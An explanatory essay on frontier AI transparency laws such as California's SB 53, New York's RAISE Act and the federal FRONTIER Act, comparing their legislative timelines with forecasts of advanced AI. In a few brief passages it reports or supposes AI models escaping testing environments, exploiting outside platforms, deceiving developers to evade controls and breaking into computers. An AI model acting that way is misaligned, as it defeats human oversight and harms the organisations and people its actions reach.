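# Short AI timelines and the slow pace of frontier AI transparency law

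## What frontier transparency laws require and why their timing is disputed

A frontier AI transparency law requires the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. It does not license or ban models. California enacted the first such American law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since followed, as John Bailey recounts in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), his comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

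The dispute over timing starts from how quickly AI may advance compared with how long legislation takes. Some forecasters give a substantial chance that AI systems able to do most human intellectual work will exist within a few years. Drafting a statute, passing it and giving companies time to comply can take just as long. If such systems do arrive that soon, a transparency law could begin to yield information only after the decisions for which it was most needed.

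### Which models and companies the law covers

A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, uses *frontier model* for the most capable foundation models of the day. Its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

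Capability is an awkward test for a statute, though, because a company wants to know whether a law binds it before it starts training, when nobody can measure what the model will be able to do. SB 53 uses a *compute threshold* instead. The Act's text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold applies to the cumulative number of operations, regardless of speed. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second without a pause, would perform 10^20 operations per second in total and reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

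The total under SB 53 includes the computing power used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, but not the computing power a finished model uses to answer questions. That omission matters more than it once did. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, found that recent gains in AI capabilities had come increasingly from work after the initial training, which SB 53 counts, and from extra computation at the time of use, which it does not. Bommasani and colleagues had called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as changing the number.

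A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The Act defines a *large frontier developer* as one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. Because the test is based on the previous year's revenue rather than investment, a well-funded new laboratory with few customers could train a model at the frontier and still have only the lighter duties.

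### What SB 53 makes developers do

The Act has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Its duties follow different schedules.

| Information | Who supplies it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least yearly; changes published within 30 days | The public |
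| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk findings from large ones only | Before or at release | The public |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
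| Anonymised summary of incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and Governor |

Nearly all of this concerns *catastrophic risk*, which the Act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

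The law centres on the **safety framework**, a document in which a large developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. The developer must then follow its framework. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer may therefore weaken its framework, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

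Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

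**Incident reports** go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the confidential portal it runs for them. The definition of a *critical safety incident* is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and does $10 million of damage but hurts nobody. On a plain reading, its developer need not report the break-in unless the agent also deceived the developer in that way.

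**Summaries of internal use** address a gap in the release-day report. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model in its own research for months before selling access, without publishing a report on it. The Office of Emergency Services gets a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every quarter, and the summary is exempt from public records requests.

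SB 53's **whistleblower protections** bar every frontier developer from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But a "covered employee" is only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact.

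**Penalties** can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives in full, covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

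SB 53 is a transparency law and a slimmer successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislators dropped the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California’s SB 53*.

### AI timelines as probabilities

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. Stating the capability matters because people who seem to disagree about dates often have different systems in mind. One common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the first *International AI Safety Report* defined as a possible future system that would match or outdo people at all or nearly all kinds of mental work. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how to define and measure AGI, whether and when anyone can build it, and how long it would then take to spread.

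With this much uncertainty, a single year is a poor summary of a forecaster's view. A hypothetical forecaster might give the capability a 10% chance of existing by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2035 and 75% by the end of 2050, with the remaining 25% for later or never. A newspaper would report her median, "AGI in 2035". A legislator who planned around that year would ignore the 30% chance that the capability arrives by the end of 2030.

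The same numbers can be used to estimate the effect of delay. If F(t) is the probability that the capability exists by date t, and a legal duty begins to apply on date a, then F(a) is the probability that the capability arrives before the duty applies. Bringing the duty forward by d years lowers that probability by F(a) − F(a − d). For the invented forecaster, moving a duty from the end of 2030 to the end of 2027 lowers the chance that it comes too late from 30% to 10%. Someone who gives the capability a 2% chance of existing by the end of 2030 gains at most two percentage points from the same change, and may reasonably prefer to use the three years to write a better law.

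*Short timelines* are forecasts that put a substantial probability on such a capability within about five years. The invented forecaster has short timelines by this definition, even though her median is 2035. People can take short timelines seriously without being confident in them. Bengio and colleagues treat three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A law that comes into force in 2030 has to make sense on all three paths.

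### The pacing problem

Bengio and colleagues describe a mismatch between technology and government. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess, and the speed of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern. They report that around the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks roughly tripled in about the time SB 53 took to go from its introduction in January 2025 to taking effect, which was quick by legislative standards.

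David Collingridge described this worry as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can change a technology fairly cheaply while it is young, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant framed this worry in 2011 as a *pacing problem*, in which successive waves of technical change overtake regulators. Tekla Emborg applies his argument to AI in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). Her best example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI, and negotiators were still disputing how to treat frontier models in the closing weeks of 2023. She also cites weaker evidence, that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users while ChatGPT took two months.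 These figures measure how fast people adopt a free online service rather than how fast its abilities grow.

Collingridge and Marchant are often cited together, but the problems they describe need different solutions. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what to put in the law. Emborg sees two ways to close Marchant's gap, faster oversight or slower technology, and concentrates on the first because it is less controversial. Transparency law is meant to address Collingridge's dilemma by providing information while there is still time to use it. But transparency laws are subject to the same delays as other statutes, so they can also lag behind the technology, as Marchant described.

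### Why the date matters so much for disclosure

California's legislators seem to have understood this. In SB 53's findings, they call for "timely and accurate information" and justify incident reporting by the need to inform authorities promptly when dangerous capabilities emerge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the Act, similarly says the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and so ease the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early on thin evidence and acting too late.

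A disclosure rule protects people mostly indirectly. Somebody has to read the report, draw a conclusion and change a decision, such as whether to buy a model, investigate a company or pass another law. Each step adds delay, and if the danger arrives before the last one, even an accurate and complete report may have changed nothing. A rule requiring seat belts in cars, by contrast, saves lives from the day drivers obey it, and if it comes five years late it still saves lives every year afterwards.

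California settled on its next step in regulating AI before the first yearly summary of incidents under SB 53 was due. The Office of Emergency Services must produce these summaries from 1 January 2027, fifteen months after Newsom signed the bill. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The agency that wrote the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which can share individual reports with other parts of government at any time, so confidential filings may have influenced them.

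People read this episode in opposite ways. Bailey at AEI thinks mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A company can rewrite its safety framework in a week, and the law will hold it to the new version. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 "lacks updateability" and argues that a federal law should also let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. Short timelines lend some support to both views. They favour a law that legislators can pass quickly, which usually means a modest one, but they also leave less time to develop stronger rules from the reports it requires.

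If AI timelines are longer, late disclosure loses much less of its value. Several years of incident reports would show patterns that no single report reveals, and legislators would have time to act on them. Some of the benefit does not depend on anyone reading the reports, because a company that knows it must publish its test results has a reason to run the tests properly. That incentive begins when the company expects the requirement to apply, which may be well before the first report appears.

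## Where the time goes between a draft bill and an enforceable duty

SB 53's duties began to apply within a year of the bill's introduction. The European Union's first duties on general-purpose models began to apply more than four years after the first draft of its AI Act, and regulators gained the power to fine violators only a year after that. Yet the duties are fairly similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that all nine share the same core: a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and publication. The laws differed more in how much else they covered, who could delay them, and how much officials still had to write after they passed.

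The table splits each attempt into stages, with months rounded.

| Law or bill | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Signature, 13 June 2024 | 38 |
| | Signature | Duties apply, 2 August 2025 | 14 |
| | Duties apply | Fines possible, 2 August 2026 | 12 |
| EU Omnibus (postpones high-risk duties) | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | In force, 27 July 2026 | 8 |
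| California SB 1047 | Introduction, 7 February 2024 | Veto, 29 September 2024 | 8 |
| California SB 53 | Introduction, 7 January 2025 | Signature, 29 September 2025 | 9 |
| | Signature | Duties and penalties apply, 1 January 2026 | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | Passage, June 2025 | 3 |
| | Passage | Signature, December 2025 | 6 |
| | Signature | Duties apply, 1 January 2027 | 12 |
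| Illinois SB 315 | Signature, July 2026 | Audits begin, 2028 | At least 17 |
| UK frontier bill | Change of government, July 2024 | No bill by September 2026 | 26 so far |
| US FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | Introduction, 23 July 2026 | Under 2 |
| | Introduction | Sponsor still rewriting it, 1 December 2026 | 4 so far |

### Drafting

Measuring from the first published bill understates how long lawmaking takes when drafting is slow. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that the European Commission launched an expert group on AI in June 2018 and published a white paper in February 2020. The Commission proposed a law fourteen months after the white paper. Measured from the white paper, the EU took five and a half years to put a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

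The United Kingdom has not got past drafting. Its 2022 policy left AI to existing regulators, who would regulate its uses but not the technology itself. The government elected in July 2024 promised to close that gap for frontier AI, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet done so. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still lists no frontier bill. Ritchie and colleagues point to the government's competing aims, because it wants AI to bring growth and better public services but also wants to limit the risks. No minister has a deadline for resolving that tension. Parliamentary opposition is a poor explanation for the delay, since a British government with a large majority can pass most of the bills it wants.

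American states have saved time by borrowing from one another's legislation. Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill from early 2026, adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds, and New York switched to them in its final text. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper saw elements of the state laws in a federal bill that two House members drafted in 2026.

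OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, uses the term "reverse federalism" for matching state laws that set a national standard before Congress acts. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes him alongside the journalist Rebecca Kern, who expects less industry resistance to a federal bill built on the New York and Illinois laws because OpenAI and Anthropic helped to shape both. She is probably right, but a legislature that borrows a text the companies have already accepted gets its law sooner by giving up whatever the companies negotiated out of the original.

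### Committees and amendments

The European Parliament and the Council of national governments must both agree to an EU law. Each adopts a position, and then they negotiate. The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022, Parliament settled its own in June 2023, and the two reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament lost time at the start because its committees argued until December 2021 about which would lead.

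The AI Act took 38 months from proposal to signature, which was slow even by EU standards. According to the European Parliament's activity report for its 2014–2019 term, laws agreed at first reading, as the AI Act was, took about 18 months on average. But at that pace the Act would have been finished in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and might well have contained no duties on frontier developers. The original bill had none, and negotiators used part of the extra time to add them.

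American state legislatures have less time, because their sessions end on fixed dates and a bill that misses the date usually waits for the next session. Opponents can therefore block a bill by delaying it, and sponsors who want a law this year have a strong reason to make concessions. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, expanded it into a transparency bill in July 2025, about two months before the session ended. The July text required developers to hire an outside evaluator, according to CSIS, but the final text only requires them to disclose whether they used one. Legislators also dropped a clause that would have had the Attorney General report to them on dangerous developers below the law's thresholds. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), published in the San Francisco Public Press, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology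 industry.

So the nine months in the table understate the effect of opposition, which in California removed duties from the law but did not change the timetable.

Utah's HB 286 had the other outcome. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had a Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, and had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Because Utah's legislature meets for 45 days each winter, one mid-session letter was enough to delay the bill by a year. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia said in December he would bring it back in the next session.

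### Signature or veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in under seven months, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill went further than anything since. CSIS notes that it placed duties on computing cluster operators and auditors as well as developers, and that its requirement for a full shutdown capability exceeded anything EU negotiators had considered. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

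California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed the state's first frontier AI duties by about a year, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2026. When he vetoed the bill, Newsom commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener based SB 53's transparency duties on its recommendations. Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly argue that Newsom could have signed the bill and commissioned the report at the same time.

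New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. The legislature can hold a bill for months before formally sending it to the governor, and the two sides use that time to negotiate a *chapter amendment*, a follow-up bill that edits the law just signed. The negotiations removed the whistleblower protections and the audit requirement, which CSIS says had met fierce opposition. They also improved the Act in places. Hochul and the legislature dropped an early version's special rule for distilled models, which are small models that developers train on the output of larger ones. CSIS reads the rule as a reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and points out that it would have missed small, powerful models made in any other way. Hochul and the legislature also added *loss of control* to the risks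 that the law covers.

### From signature to the application date

SB 53 gave companies three months to prepare, the RAISE Act gives them a year, and the EU gave them a year from the day the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

A new law needs some gap between signing and taking effect, because companies need time to write the safety frameworks they must publish. How long the gap should be is harder to say. Three months sufficed in California, presumably because the large developers had mostly published voluntary frameworks already. New York's duties are close to California's and fall on largely the same companies, which will have complied with SB 53 for a full year before the RAISE Act applies. The extra nine months therefore make little difference to them. The extra time is more useful to the state, which has to set up a new oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services.

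Illinois has a better case for waiting. SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of a developer's compliance with its own safeguards, and those audits start in 2028. Few firms have audited a frontier developer, and there is no settled method. If the duty had applied at once, every large developer would have had to hire from the same few auditors, some of whom already work for these developers.

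The gap also gives opponents a second chance to block a law. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Colorado, which had passed a broad AI Act in 2024 aimed more at the users and sellers of AI than at frontier developers, then faced suits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. No court ruled on them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement on 14 May 2026. Colorado had already postponed the original law once, to 30 June 2026, so the state repealed it about six weeks before anyone had to comply.

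The EU similarly postponed part of the AI Act. The Act's *high-risk* duties, which cover AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring, credit and education, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were running late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

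The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties it postponed were due to apply. Until the deal was done, a company that made hiring software had to prepare for the August 2026 deadline without knowing whether it would be postponed. The episode shows that the EU's institutions can pass an AI law in eight months when they have a deadline and a narrow text. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

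### Secondary rules

Many statutes leave the details to others. The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models four further duties, covering evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. CSIS notes that the Act words all four broadly. The specifics went into a Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from industry, academics and civil society. The most disputed point was the use of outside evaluators, which industry said the Act did not require. The final code requires them unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

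The Act called for the code by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties applied. For most of the year that the Act seemed to give companies to prepare, they were waiting to learn what the code would require, though successive public drafts gave them a fair idea.

SB 53 avoids this stage almost entirely, because each company writes its own framework, and that explains much of California's speed.

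A federal law would probably be slower. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite and consider comments, and issue a final rule with reasons. In a 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The sample was not representative, and a statutory deadline can speed an agency up, but even the fastest rule took about twice as long as the leading federal AI bill would allow.

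The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would set a 180-day deadline for three rulemakings: on minimum requirements for safety frameworks, on the licensing of independent verification organisations, and on which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules, and the appointee would need staff. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for comments, and the White House can take up to 90 days to review an important rule, so hardly any of the 180 days would remain for writing.

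Missing the deadline would delay some duties more than others. The bill makes large developers publish a safety framework within a year of enactment and lists what it must contain, so that duty could start without the rules. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, but no organisation could be licensed until the licensing rules exist.

### First reports and the enforcement date

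In California and New York, the duties and the power to penalise breaches take effect together, but in the EU the duties came first. Article 113 of the AI Act applied the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 but delayed the article on fines until 2 August 2026, so for twelve months a developer could break the law without facing a fine. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, more than six years after the Commission proposed the Act.

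A year without fines can reasonably be defended when the code is three weeks old. Companies and regulators can work out what the wording means before fines apply, and most developers would rather comply than be caught out later. But the year was useful only to the extent that the regulator spent it asking questions. Without a penalty, outsiders who wanted to know about the models of 2025 had only weak assurance that developers' answers were complete.

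A federal audit under the FRONTIER Act would follow the same one-year timeline as the safety framework, so a developer could publish its framework and engage its first auditor on the same day. The auditor would then need some months to check whether the developer was following the framework before reporting.

### Which delays bought anything

These delays are better judged by whether the time produced something that could not have been produced with the law already in force. Sorting them by who caused them would count public consultation as useful and lobbying as waste, regardless of what either produced.

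Illinois's wait for auditors was justified, because a duty to hire auditors achieves nothing until there are auditors to hire. Most of the time spent on the EU's code was also justified, since companies needed to know what their duties meant. The expert report that followed California's veto was valuable, but the delay was mostly unjustified, because a disclosure law in force during 2025 would have given the experts more information. New York's year of preparation was unjustified for companies already subject to California's law. Nothing useful came from the months that the European Parliament's committees spent arguing over who was in charge, or from Utah's lost year.

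Opponents of these bills would object that the test assumes the law is worth having. Someone who thought SB 1047 would have driven developers out of California, or fixed the wrong threshold in statute, sees the veto as the most useful event in the chronology. Counting months can't settle that disagreement, because it is about the content of the bills. The chronology does show that opposition has rarely stopped frontier legislation for good. In California and New York, legislators tried again or negotiated, and passed something lighter.

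### The federal attempt

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that they released the draft to collect comments before introducing a bill.

Comments on the draft came quickly. Business groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported it. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the preemption clause, which would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Hendrix reports that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the preemption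 clause. Trahan told reporters that something needed to happen that year but that she could not "speculate on how long it's going to take", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

The legislative calendar was the next obstacle. As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because it also covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and job training. The sponsors split it up. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the sponsors introduced it on 23 July and that the House referred it the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the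 Science, Space and Technology Committee.

Seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress, and the text shows some signs of haste. The definitions are numbered 1 to 22, but other clauses refer to them by letter, as "subsection (l)" or "subsection (o)". A committee would normally catch such errors. The preemption clause also changed between the draft and the bill, and now covers only new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but no longer expires. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

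By 17 September none of the package had reached the House floor. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. On 16 September, 107 Democrats had asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Even without opposition, the bill faced delay during those weeks because most of the House was about to go home and campaign.

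The election of 3 November, in which Democrats won both chambers, changed the bargain. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that made preemption a floor, so weaker state laws would give way and stricter ones would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. Other revisions would let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards and would require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models. A Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) said that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

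His hesitation is easy to understand. Industry and many Republicans stood to gain a single national rulebook from the FRONTIER Act, and a floor that states can exceed takes most of that away.

Any bill the current Congress has not passed lapses when the 120th Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text the next day, but the bill gets a new number and a new referral, and any committee approval is void. This would set back the eleven bills that cleared the Science Committee more than the FRONTIER Act, which had got no further than referral by early September. The deadline has a larger effect on bargaining, because it gives Democrats a reason to wait. Kern suggests that they could hold out for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting terms negotiated in the current Congress.

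Democrats have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but any frontier AI law in the next two years will still need some Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get a vote at all. It will also need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

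If all of this goes well and the President signs a bill with the FRONTIER Act's deadlines on 1 July 2027, the three sets of rules would be due on 28 December 2027. The first safety frameworks would be due on 1 July 2028, just over two years after the discussion draft. If the licensing rules took four years, the average the Government Accountability Office found, independent verification could not begin before mid-2031.

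## How the forecasts compare with the dates in the laws

One group of forecasters expects AI systems to surpass the best human AI researchers before mid-2028, when the first federal safety frameworks could be due. A much larger panel of experts gives artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of existing by about 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones and partly because the forecasters disagree about AI.

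### What the forecasters expect, and when

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has forecast several AI milestones. The first is the *automated coder*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's newest forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is for the *superhuman AI researcher*. A company with such a system would do better relying on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The group also forecasts a *top-expert AI*, which would outdo the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

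In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) forecasts that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has seen more of AI development than most people and has a stake in the answer. He doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it may not need to, because most progress in the field comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

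The panel's question was more demanding. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

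AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, notes that only 10% of invited researchers replied and that those at frontier companies are probably under-represented. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the question on the "first general AI system" requires a system to pass written tests and a robot to assemble a model car. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke simply of AGI in the interview covered by Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

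| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | In two to three years |
| AI Futures Project (Brendan Halstead) | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
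| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that trains its successor | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (expert panel) | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |

Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have described what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A legislator also needs to account for the chance of a slowdown. If she accepts a 50% chance of top-expert AI before 2028 without a slowdown, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date, her estimate should be about 38%.

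Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts separately asked when machines could do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, but the 50% date was 2098 instead of 2042. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year difference.

### Which milestone matters to a lawmaker

Some of the spread in the table comes from differences between the milestones. The panel's AGI has to be on sale at a reasonable price, so a company could use a very capable system in its own research for months before it counted. But top-expert AI must be at least as capable as the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues still expect it much sooner, so they and the panel disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance.

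Different duties in a transparency law call for different AI milestones. California's SB 53 is mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and an AI system could give expert help with an attack long before it could replace workers such as accountants. Any AGI date is therefore too late to serve as a deadline for addressing those dangers. The automation of AI research is the most important milestone for the duty to report on internal use, and it could also bring every later milestone forward.

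*How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's sketch of possible regulation, uses an example in which full-speed development takes 1.5 years to get from the automated coder to top-expert AI. If a legislature introduced a bill on the day the first automated coder appeared and moved at the pace of New York's RAISE Act, the bill's duties would apply about four months after top-expert AI arrived. At California's pace, they would apply six months before it arrived. The 1.5 years is only an assumption, but the example shows why a legislator might want to act on a milestone well before the one she fears.

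### The evidence behind the November forecasts

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Their main finding, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

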